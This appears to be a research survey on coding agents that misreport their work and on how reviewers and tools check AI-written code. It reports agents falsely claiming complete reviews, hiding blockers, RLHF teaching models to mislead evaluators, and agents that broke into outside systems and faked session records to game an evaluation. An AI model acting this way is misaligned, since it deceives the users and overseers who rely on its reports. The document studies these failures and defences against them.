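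Reports that don't mention skipped files are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never seen the contents of 85 of the files, because a program can compile a file without displaying it to the agent. A human reviewer might reasonably skip some files too, and might not list them. But the agent had been asked about scope, and most readers would take that sentence to mean a full review.

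Models can clearly report the gaps in their work. In one run of the proof review, Claude Opus 5 identified the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It was this clear about the gaps in a minority of its incomplete reviews.

### What the false claims concealed

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that looked at every file. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the code, not because they made the claim. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

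Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects, 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Readers of these agents' reports at least knew that some work remained. A reader who receives a false claim that a review is complete, with no defects listed, has little reason to look further and may let faulty code through.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to use subagents or to work alone. With subagents, agents covered more files and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9% when working alone. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty.

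That conclusion depends on whether misleading reports are counted as a share of incomplete reviews or of all reviews. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third, from about 276 to 183. Agents were no more likely to disclose gaps in their work, but they left fewer reviews incomplete, which is a real improvement for someone relying on the reports.

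The researchers made the jobs demanding partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 80.4% is a poor estimate for everyday work. Explicit false claims appeared in 35.9% of all 1,140 runs. That this is close to the 37.24% from SWE-chat is a coincidence, since the runs were deliberately long reviews and the SWE-chat figure comes from whatever developers happened to be doing.

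### Developers' own honesty tests

AI developers now test whether their models falsely report work as finished, and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is among the cards that score "false completion claims". The card for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

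Counting only explicit false claims misses part of the problem. In the reviewing test, Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of the twelve models, making such claims in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews. Including silence raises its figure to 75.6%, near the middle of the group.

OpenAI also tests for omissions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves with a broken search tool. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception" (a blocker is something that stops the work). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the two models, reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced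 these omissions.

If an instruction is enough to make a model mention a missing file, the model probably had the information and left it out. That is encouraging, because an instruction is easy to add. But the instructions come with Codex, so people who use the same models through other tools may have to write their own.

Some honesty tests don't cover an agent's reports of its own work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to say things it knows are false. An agent that reports a task as done too early usually has no such instruction, so a model could improve on tests of one behavior and get worse on tests of the other.

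### Training as a possible cause

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a finished job from a confident claim that the job is finished, making the claim may be an easier way to earn a high score than doing the work.

In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a grader gives 10 points for a complete review, 4 for one that admits gaps, and 0 for one it catches falsely claiming to be complete. If the grader catches such claims with probability p, an incomplete review that claims to be complete scores an average of 10 × (1 − p) points. That is more than the 4 points for admitting the gaps whenever p is below 60%, and a grader that reads only the final report will catch far fewer than 60% of false claims.

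*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually scores answers by predicting how people would rate them. For programming problems, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a predictor. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by running a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

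Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it, although the model had barely improved at the task. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

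The students judged code that came without a report. In the other half of the experiment, the model had to argue for its answer to a question about a long text, which is closer to a work report. One of the rewards used to train the model for this task was based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers. After training with that reward, the model got people to accept 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

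These models were small by today's standards, and none of them described actions they had taken. In later work, Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, which it says reduced the problem. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, possibly because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having skipped part of a possible one.

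*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites an example in which the grader was also a model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and its scores rose without a gain in accuracy.

Giving the grader the full session record should help, but agents may learn to falsify the record too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Some expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways to tamper with them. An investigation by the evaluator METR, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

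False reports could also arise even if training never rewarded misleading ones. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, finishing a task and claiming to have finished it would have earned the same reward. The model could then have learned to do either, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

Agents may also treat recognizing a text as checking it, and describe the expected version instead of the one they were given. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. GPT-4 made a similar error with the edited `get_min` function.

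Training is a plausible cause of overclaiming, and Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that the mechanism can work. But Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes overclaiming in work reports. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a grader given only the final report and the other with a grader also given the session record, then compare their reports on unfinished jobs.

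The grader in such a test would also have to reward agents for reporting real progress, because an agent can avoid every false claim by reporting almost nothing. In one of the SWE-chat cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had only some of the supporting code. Deleting the list would have made the report faithful, but a user would learn more from a list that kept the finished items and marked the button as unfinished.

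## How reviewers treat changes they know a model wrote

Unfaithful descriptions and reports would do less harm if reviewers discounted whatever a model writes. Most reviewers say they do, but the evidence from two experiments is mixed. Disclosing AI use made people look longer at some of the code in one experiment and made no detectable difference to their ratings in the other. Neither experiment measured whether people caught more defects.

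### What practitioners say they do

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents the same questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 of the AI-generated ones.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
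| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Main reason to approve: an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Would block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Individually, 64.9% of respondents gave AI-written changes less initial trust, 24.3% trusted both kinds equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. The question about doubt was about a part of the change that is probably fine but that the reviewer can't verify in time.

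The distrust extended to the material that accompanies the code. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to treat the presence of tests as a reason to approve. This is sensible, since a model that gets a task wrong can write a test that contains the same mistake.

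The evidence that respondents discount explanations is weaker. The fall from 15.9% to 8.8% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was also no significant difference in how often respondents said a clear description influences their initial trust. Someone can start with a low opinion of AI-written code and still think better of it after reading a clear description.

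The survey may exaggerate the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, which encouraged respondents to give a different answer for AI. Respondents may also have pictured a small fix by a colleague for the first question and a sprawling change from a stranger for the second, in which case authorship explains only part of the difference.

### What respondents wanted instead of a plausible account

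Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents which information would most help them review efficiently. A clear statement of intent was the most popular choice for both kinds of change, but it fell from 70.3% for human-written changes to 47.7% for AI-written ones. The share who wanted a summary of which parts AI generated and which a person edited rose from 11.7% to 35.6%, and the share who wanted an ownership statement, such as "I can explain and maintain this change," rose from 16.3% to 33.9%.

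Respondents were no more likely to favor just naming a maintainer when a change was AI-written, so they seem to have wanted a person who accepts responsibility. They were also twice as likely to cite unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review (29.3% against 14.6%), while technical reasons such as weak tests hardly changed. In written answers, some asked for evidence such as benchmark results or confirmation that somebody had run the generated examples.

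An agent can write an ownership statement as easily as it writes the rest of the description, so the statement helps only if a person who understands the change is available to answer questions. In the payment example, a reviewer wouldn't learn from the statement that the code retries refused cards. But the reviewer could ask what happens when a bank refuses a card, and an author who understood the code would notice the mistake. Several tools now try to supply evidence that reviewers can run or inspect without relying on the author's answers.

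### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files presented as pull requests. In two of the files, a header labelled certain segments as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The researchers took the code from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects, shortened it and planted defects. Each of seven segments carried the label for some participants but not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

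Participants looked longer at labelled segments, especially complex ones. The label added about 5 seconds to the average 15 seconds spent on a six-line segment, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time spent on a 25-line segment. It made little difference for the simplest segments.

The label did not change the length of the jumps between the points where participants' eyes rested. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone who reads a segment twice looks at it for longer without making shorter jumps, and may notice a fault on the second reading. They also cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. Counting the planted defects that participants found would have been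 a better test of thoroughness, but the researchers chose not to assess this.

Besides disclosing AI use, the label highlighted the segment and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used the prompt. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether the tool had followed its instructions, while others read the prompt first to learn what the code was for. Using the prompt may account for some of the extra time, so a label that said only "written by AI" might have a smaller effect.

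Showing the prompt could still be valuable, because it gives the reviewer a statement of intent that the agent didn't write.

Twenty of the 32 participants said the label didn't change their approach. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," one said. The other 12 changed what they looked for. People who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while people who trusted it less concentrated on logic. Disclosure can therefore draw attention away from a fault. A reviewer who trusts models with logic might check the payment change for clear names and tidy layout and miss a fault in its logic.

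### One line in a commit message

Many disclosures are less conspicuous than a highlighted block. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested a single-sentence disclosure. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four code changes by fictional authors. Each commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." The page also gave the author's job title as either Level 1 Engineer, the most junior level, or Principal Engineer. The researchers randomly assigned combinations of sentence and job title to the changes.

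The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). The same code received higher ratings for quality, readability and security when it came from a Principal Engineer, and the author's perceived competence rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Seniority made no difference to the number of comments.

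The experiment made rank more prominent than AI use, so these results don't show that reviewers care about rank and not about AI. The author's job title appeared beside their photo in a header that stayed on screen, and the questionnaire after each review began by asking for the author's level. The AI disclosure appeared only in the commit message, and the researchers never asked participants whether they had noticed it. Some had, since 28 of 238 written responses mentioned AI when the message disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when the message denied it.

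An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company found that AI use lowered competence ratings by the equivalent of about 0.28 on Butler and colleagues' scale. The new result rules out an average drop even half that large. But if fewer than about 46% of participants noticed the disclosure, a drop of 0.28 among those who did would still fit the data.

Butler and colleagues think the penalty was absent because their participants were used to AI. Nearly all (97.8%) used it to write code, and the penalty in the earlier experiment came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. This explanation is plausible, but the new experiment had too few non-users to test it.

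Ratings also don't measure how carefully people reviewed the code. Three of the four changes contained a total of eight planted defects, but the paper reports only how many comments people left, not how many defects they found. Some participants left no comments even on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

The experiment and the survey have compatible findings because they covered different cases. Reviewers in the experiment were told that a human had written the change with AI assistance, while survey respondents were asked about changes generated mainly by AI. Much of the respondents' worry was about changes that nobody could explain or would take responsibility for, and neither experiment tested how reviewers respond to those.

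### Decisions about wrong code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with correct and incorrect code revisions, comes closer to measuring missed defects. Each revision carried a "human" or "AI" label, which had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted it. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Khojah and colleagues' participants spent the most extra time on labelled segments when the code was complex, but that extra time may not be enough to make up for the difficulty.

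Telling people that a model wrote the code may help in some tasks. In a laboratory study by N. Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, telling students this increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. But the study had only 28 participants, who were repairing the code themselves rather than deciding whether to approve it.

Reviewers may also become less cautious with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with these pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose, by 6.1 points between earlier and later reviews, though its other results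 were mixed. Reviewers may have become complacent, or they may have learned which tasks agents handle well. Approval rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure how many of the approved changes were faulty.

### Volume and authors who cannot explain their changes

Reviewers who want to be careful also need time. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of developers there and received 2,590 usable responses. Roughly 240 to 320 respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding answered each question about how their experience had changed.

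| Experience as a reviewer | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

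The last row is surprising given the second, because respondents say that descriptions now lack context less often but that authors are less able to explain their changes. When authors wrote their own descriptions, a good one was some evidence that the author understood the code. A model can now write an equally good description for an author who has barely looked at the change, so reviewers who still take a clear description as a sign of a careful author will trust it too much.

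Several interviewees described authors like this. One asked an author about a decision, and the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another, who ended up coaching an author's AI tool through review comments, complained of "zero responsibility on the authors."

The wider survey suggests less of a problem than the interviews do. Only 24% of respondents said that authors couldn't explain a change in at least half of cases, and more thought authors had become better at addressing review comments (31%) than worse (24%). The interviewees may see more of the problem because they review so much.

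One interviewee used to review less rigorously when the author had a good record, but now gives every pull request the "exact same scrutiny" as an intern's work. That level of scrutiny is hard to sustain. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has four hours a day for 12 changes, or 20 minutes each. If AI doubles the changes to 24, and distrust makes the reviewer want to spend 40 minutes on each, the reviewer can properly review only six. The reviewer has to choose which six, and reading the descriptions is the quickest way to tell which changes look risky.

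An AI label is little help with this choice when most changes have one. Interviewees disagreed about the label's value. One checks every condition in code that a person wrote, and another said disclosure makes them ask whether the change is needed at all. Others found it hard to say how much of a change was AI-written, or didn't find disclosures useful.

### Distrusting models but accepting an explanation

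A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code in general can still approve a particular change without checking it, because its description can make it look like an exception. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 10% of agents' changes are faulty, twice the rate for colleagues. Using the earlier figures for the payment change, skipping the 20-minute check would then lose an average of 60 minutes. If a specific, sensible description lowers the reviewer's estimate for this change to 3%, the expected loss falls to 18 minutes, and the reviewer approves without checking. The same reviewer could truthfully say in a survey that they trust AI-written code half as much as their colleagues' code.

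A suspicious reviewer who checks every claim in the payment description finds nothing false, and may therefore trust the whole change more.

Even reviewers who rely on their own reasoning aren't fully independent of the explanation. More than half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents approve an AI-written change mainly because they have reasoned through its critical cases, but the explanation can affect which cases they consider critical. A reviewer who has just read about timeouts will probably think through repeated slow responses and a final failure, but may never think of a refused card. That reviewer would honestly report having relied on their own judgement, even though the description had influenced the result.

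People still use text when they know a model wrote it. Participants in Gao and colleagues' study knew that their recommendations came from an AI, but followed them more often when the AI gave reasons. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 79% of the developers who answered a question about using AI in review said they used it to understand pull requests and guide their attention. In a related question, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. A reviewer could guard against this by thinking through a change before reading any explanation, for example by listing the ways a payment can fail, but that takes time, and many other changes may be waiting.

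## Tools that tie an explanation to evidence

Reviewers who distrust a description still have to check it, and few have time to compare every claim with the code. Several tools try to reduce this work. Some automatically compare the text with the evidence and flag claims that don't match. Others link each statement to the code it describes, or rearrange the review so that reviewers focus on where a mistake would do the most harm.

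### Checking a work report claim by claim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* introduces a checker called FaithDetector, which the researchers built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works in four steps:

1. It takes in the agent's complete report and the session record up to that point, but nothing from later in the session, such as a user's complaint.
2. It picks out the claims in the report that the record could confirm or contradict.
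3. It compares each claim with the record, looking for the kinds of error that agents had admitted to in other sessions. For a claim that work is complete, for example, it checks how much of the work the record covers.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt from the record and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had randomly sampled to estimate how common unfaithful reports are. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

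| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

Only 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with 9.8% of those the plain prompt didn't flag and about 20% of all claims. A reader can therefore reasonably be a little less wary of claims FaithDetector doesn't flag. It raised about one false alarm for every ten reports.

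FaithDetector caught the report that wrongly described a list as having "infinite scroll", while the plain prompt found no clear unfaithful claims in that summary. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages. The agent reported that the command had generated `package-lock.json`, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the record showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, though a stricter team might have counted the flag as a catch.

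That case suggests that part of FaithDetector's advantage may come from having the researchers' definition of "unfaithful". The plain prompt included neither a definition nor an instruction to check every claim, so the model may have mentioned only the clearest problems. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of their list of error types, and that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes. They also haven't tested whether the detector's warnings change readers' decisions.

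### Checking review comments against the diff

FaithDetector can check a claim that the tests passed against the record of the test run, but *HalluJudge* has only the diff. It checks comments from Atlassian's AI code reviewer and treats a comment as ungrounded if any of its claims lacks support in the diff. In one example, a change made a program fetch user records without waiting for each reply. The AI reviewer warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but the diff didn't touch any queries.

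The researchers tried four prompts. With the simplest, a model scores the comment from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported). With the most elaborate, the model looks for evidence that the diff supports the comment, then for evidence that it doesn't. It also matches each claim with lines of the diff and checks whether the comment goes beyond the change, then weighs the results.

Three people had labelled 143 comments and judged 32 of them ungrounded. The elaborate prompt did best, with precision and recall both at 0.85 using Google's Gemini 3. These figures are probably averages that also count sound comments correctly passed, so the share of ungrounded comments caught could be well above or below 85%. Recall on the 32 ungrounded comments alone could not be 0.85, because catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88.

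Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The simple prompt cost $0.009 per comment, with an F1 score of 0.82, and the elaborate one cost about $0.014.

A second test used 557 comments that developers had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at work. Developers liked 67% of the comments that the elaborate prompt with Gemini 3 judged to be grounded, and the researchers conclude from this that HalluJudge's judgements match developers' preferences well. But developers liked 66% of all 557 comments, so removing the flagged ones would hardly have raised the approval rate, and it would have removed 35% of the comments they liked. Some of those may have been useful because they drew on knowledge from outside the diff, which HalluJudge counts against a comment. Developers may also like false comments, so their approval is a weak test of accuracy.

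### Omissions and influence

Both tools check what a text claims, so they could easily miss what it leaves out. A checker that looks for evidence of "retries on timeout" in the payment change will find it. The prompt in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting commit messages that don't match their code, also has the model consider whether the message leaves out any important changes. That question could expose the payment fault, which the quick manual checks could not. But to answer it, the model has to read the whole diff and judge which details are important, so it can make the same mistakes as a reviewer.

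Another weakness is that accompanying text can sway a model's verdict on code that hasn't changed, as Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*.

### Using an agent's claims to find faults

A session record can help a reviewer find faults in the code as well as in the report. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers a coding agent's session record along with its diff. In one case, the agent added a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions with the library, and the agent wrote that its new feature would still use them.

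An AI reviewer tested that claim by registering a function that always returns 999. The library's existing method returned 999, but the new one returned 1, so the new method was ignoring the registered function. The agent's claim was false, but it was specific enough that testing it led the reviewer directly to the fault.

Reviewers with the diff and the project's code, but no session record, found an average of 23.03% of the known problems in 339 changes. With the full record they found 25.87%, although the record helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. With the record organised into an "evidence-linked map", they found 30.35%. With a simpler version built around the agent's messages, they found 29.03% and had less text to process. How the record is presented may therefore matter more than how much of it the reviewer gets.

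A model identified the "known problems" by comparing each change with a reference solution. On 100 human-reviewed pull requests, a similar method recovered 81% of the reviewers' comments, so it is a reasonable substitute for human comments. But no people took part as reviewers in the study, and a record that helps a model could easily overwhelm a person.

### Security explanations linked to code

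In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested linked explanations with people. Static analysis tools look for possible security weaknesses by applying fixed rules to code without running it. Their warnings are often terse, and some are false alarms. The researchers' plugin, SAFE, uses one of these tools to detect weaknesses and a model only to explain the warnings.

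Before writing, the model has to look up the rule behind the warning and read the flagged code. It also has to read both ends of the path that untrusted data takes through the program, such as a website's search box and the database query that uses the search text. The explanation opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by fixed sections on the problem, why it matters, where it occurs and how to fix it. Each step in the data's path has its own short explanation and a link to the file and line. The original warning stays available word for word.

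Twenty-four participants used both this version and its predecessor, which sent the model the warning and a code snippet in a single request. The researchers varied the order. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to work through five warnings about a Java web application, deciding whether each was real and suggesting a fix. Five of the ten warnings were false alarms. Half of the participants had less than a year's experience with Java.

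| | Earlier version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Suggested fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Typical time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

Only the improvement in usability was statistically significant. The rise in correct fixes is promising but rests on small numbers, roughly 13 out of 32 with the redesign and 6 out of 32 without it. Participants ran out of time and judged only 124 of a possible 240 warnings. The researchers acknowledge that the similar accuracy of the two versions doesn't show they are equally good.

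Participants also rated five statements about each version on a five-point scale. The largest gain, 0.67 points, was for "clear next steps to fix the vulnerabilities", with a p-value of 0.057 after correction for the five comparisons. The smallest, 0.04 points, was for trust in the tool's assessment.

These results are for the whole redesign, which changed the layout, the links and the model's access to the code together. The earlier version also let people click through the steps in the data's path. In interviews, participants mostly attributed the difference to the fixed sections, the short summary and the reduced clicking. Better organisation may therefore have contributed more to the results than better evidence. Separating the two effects would require testing a version with the new layout and the old explanations.

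### Why flat trust may be a good result

The interviews suggest why the explanations became easier to act on without becoming more believable. The links showed participants which line to change so they could start on a fix, but participants tended to read the code themselves to judge whether the warning was real. Six said the links or the highlighted code raised their confidence, but two said these made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

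Johnson and colleagues had expected trust to rise, but half of the warnings were false alarms, so a general rise in trust would have been a bad sign. Readers should trust an explanation more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and these effects could cancel out in an average.

Trust that stays flat also looks like a good result if reviewers should check whenever checking takes less time than they would expect to lose by skipping it. In the payment example, a confident description lowered the reviewer's estimate of the risk, and the reviewer stopped checking. A link that cuts the check from 20 minutes to 8 without lowering that estimate makes checking clearly worthwhile, because the expected loss from skipping it is still 30 minutes.

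This reading of the trust result is optimistic. It rests on one question put to 24 people, and the study can't show that they trusted the right warnings, because it couldn't measure their accuracy well.

### Real evidence for the wrong claim

A link can lead to a real line of code that doesn't support the claim. In the payment change, a tool might link "retries on timeout, up to three attempts" to `for attempt in range(3)`. That line limits the code to three attempts, which might satisfy a hurried reviewer, but it doesn't show which errors trigger a retry. A link to `except Exception` could reveal that the code also retries after errors other than timeouts.

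Coding agents already make this kind of mistake in their reports. In one SWE-chat session, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card. The agent instead edited a list on the settings page, but reported that the message would appear in the card. A link to the edit would have led to real, recent code about the same error message. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live server. The server was healthy, but it was still running an older version without the fix.

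*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that a report name the exact version it describes, the conditions the agent tested, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. Putting the evidence beside the claim can be enough to expose a problem. One agent ran a tool that checks code for style problems and errors, filtered the output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." Anyone who saw that line beside the claim could notice that it doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found one.

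Links also help only if people open them. In the SAFE study, five of the 16 participants covered by usage logs for the redesigned version never jumped from a step to the code. The other 11 did so 106 times in total. Readers who see links but don't follow them may still find the explanation more convincing, which would raise trust without any checking.

Johnson and colleagues' earliest prototype sometimes explained false alarms as though they were real vulnerabilities. The redesigned model still can't change the analysis tool's verdict, so its links may lend support to a false warning.

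### A review in three levels

Checkers and links leave the order of the review alone. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues worked with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, to redesign the whole process for large changes by coding agents. Seventeen practitioners listed 64 difficulties with reviewing such changes and voted on how serious they were. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Seven of the participants returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers developed into a prototype with three levels:

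- **Overview:** The reviewer sees diagrams of the change and a guided tour in which the model explains its choices. Another view shows how much text the model generated for each part, which might reveal a part it neglected.
- **File analysis:** The tool marks files and lines as riskier if the project has rarely changed them. A second model, the "judge", looks for problems and marks them with traffic-light colours. A "security cage" limits what the agent can do on the reviewer's computer.
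- **Code snippets:** The tool splits the change into the smallest groups of edits that compile and pass the tests together. Each group links to the relevant part of the user's request and of the model's written reasoning.

The aim is to match review effort to the risk of each part of a change. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that understanding what a model changed is easier than knowing where to trust it. Without signs of risk, developers have to read everything equally carefully, which becomes impractical as changes grow.

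Some of these signals are better protected from a misleading description than others. The user's request doesn't depend on what the agent claims, and neither does a risk score based on how often a line has changed, because the agent can't rewrite the project's history. But the guided tour and the written reasoning are also model-written explanations, and the judge's verdict comes from a model too. The researchers recommend presenting the judge as a guide to where to look and making clear that it can be wrong.

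### What users have and haven't tested

To evaluate the JetBrains prototype, researchers showed 43 practitioners an animated demonstration and surveyed them. They had discarded 54 other responses that appeared to be model-written. No published test has had people review real code with the prototype. On a five-point scale, the snippet level scored 3.91, file analysis 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Of the respondents, 72% said they would use such a tool, and 63% expected it to make reviewing less work than their current tools do.

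About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, so some were rating ideas they had helped develop. The survey also measured expectations, and people in the meal experiment tended to like the designs that worked worst for them. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the workflow would help anyone find more defects.

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) groups changed functions by which ones call each other, so that a reviewer can follow the program's logic across files. Ordinary review tools list changes file by file, but in a sample of 15 pull requests, 58 of the 110 called functions that a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from the function that called them.

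Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. CG-Diff helped them orient themselves and navigate the change with less searching and scrolling. However, some functions appeared in several groups, which could be disorienting, and changes outside functions were harder to notice. Reviewers could therefore miss a fault, for example if an agent changed a time limit that the program sets outside any function.

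CG-Diff works out its groups from the code, so it doesn't depend on a model's account of the change. But it suits only some changes. Calls connected at least half of the changed functions in about 40% of the 7,490 pull requests analysed, and in the median pull request they connected only 30%.

### The time that extra steps take

The JetBrains workflow also adds steps to every review. If the overview and file analysis took five minutes per change, a reviewer with 24 changes a day would spend two hours on them before looking at any snippets. These steps could be worthwhile for a change across forty files, but the seven-line payment diff takes less time to read than its overview would. Several survey respondents wanted to move freely between the levels, which would let them skip the overview and file analysis for small changes.

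The order of the levels may be a bigger problem than the time. A reviewer who starts with the model's tour learns its account of the change before seeing any code. In the meal experiment, one of the designs that reduced overreliance had people decide first, and this workflow does the opposite. A team could start with the diagrams and risk scores and hold back the tour until the reviewer has looked at the riskiest files. But the reviewer would then have to work out the purpose of the change from the user's request and the code.
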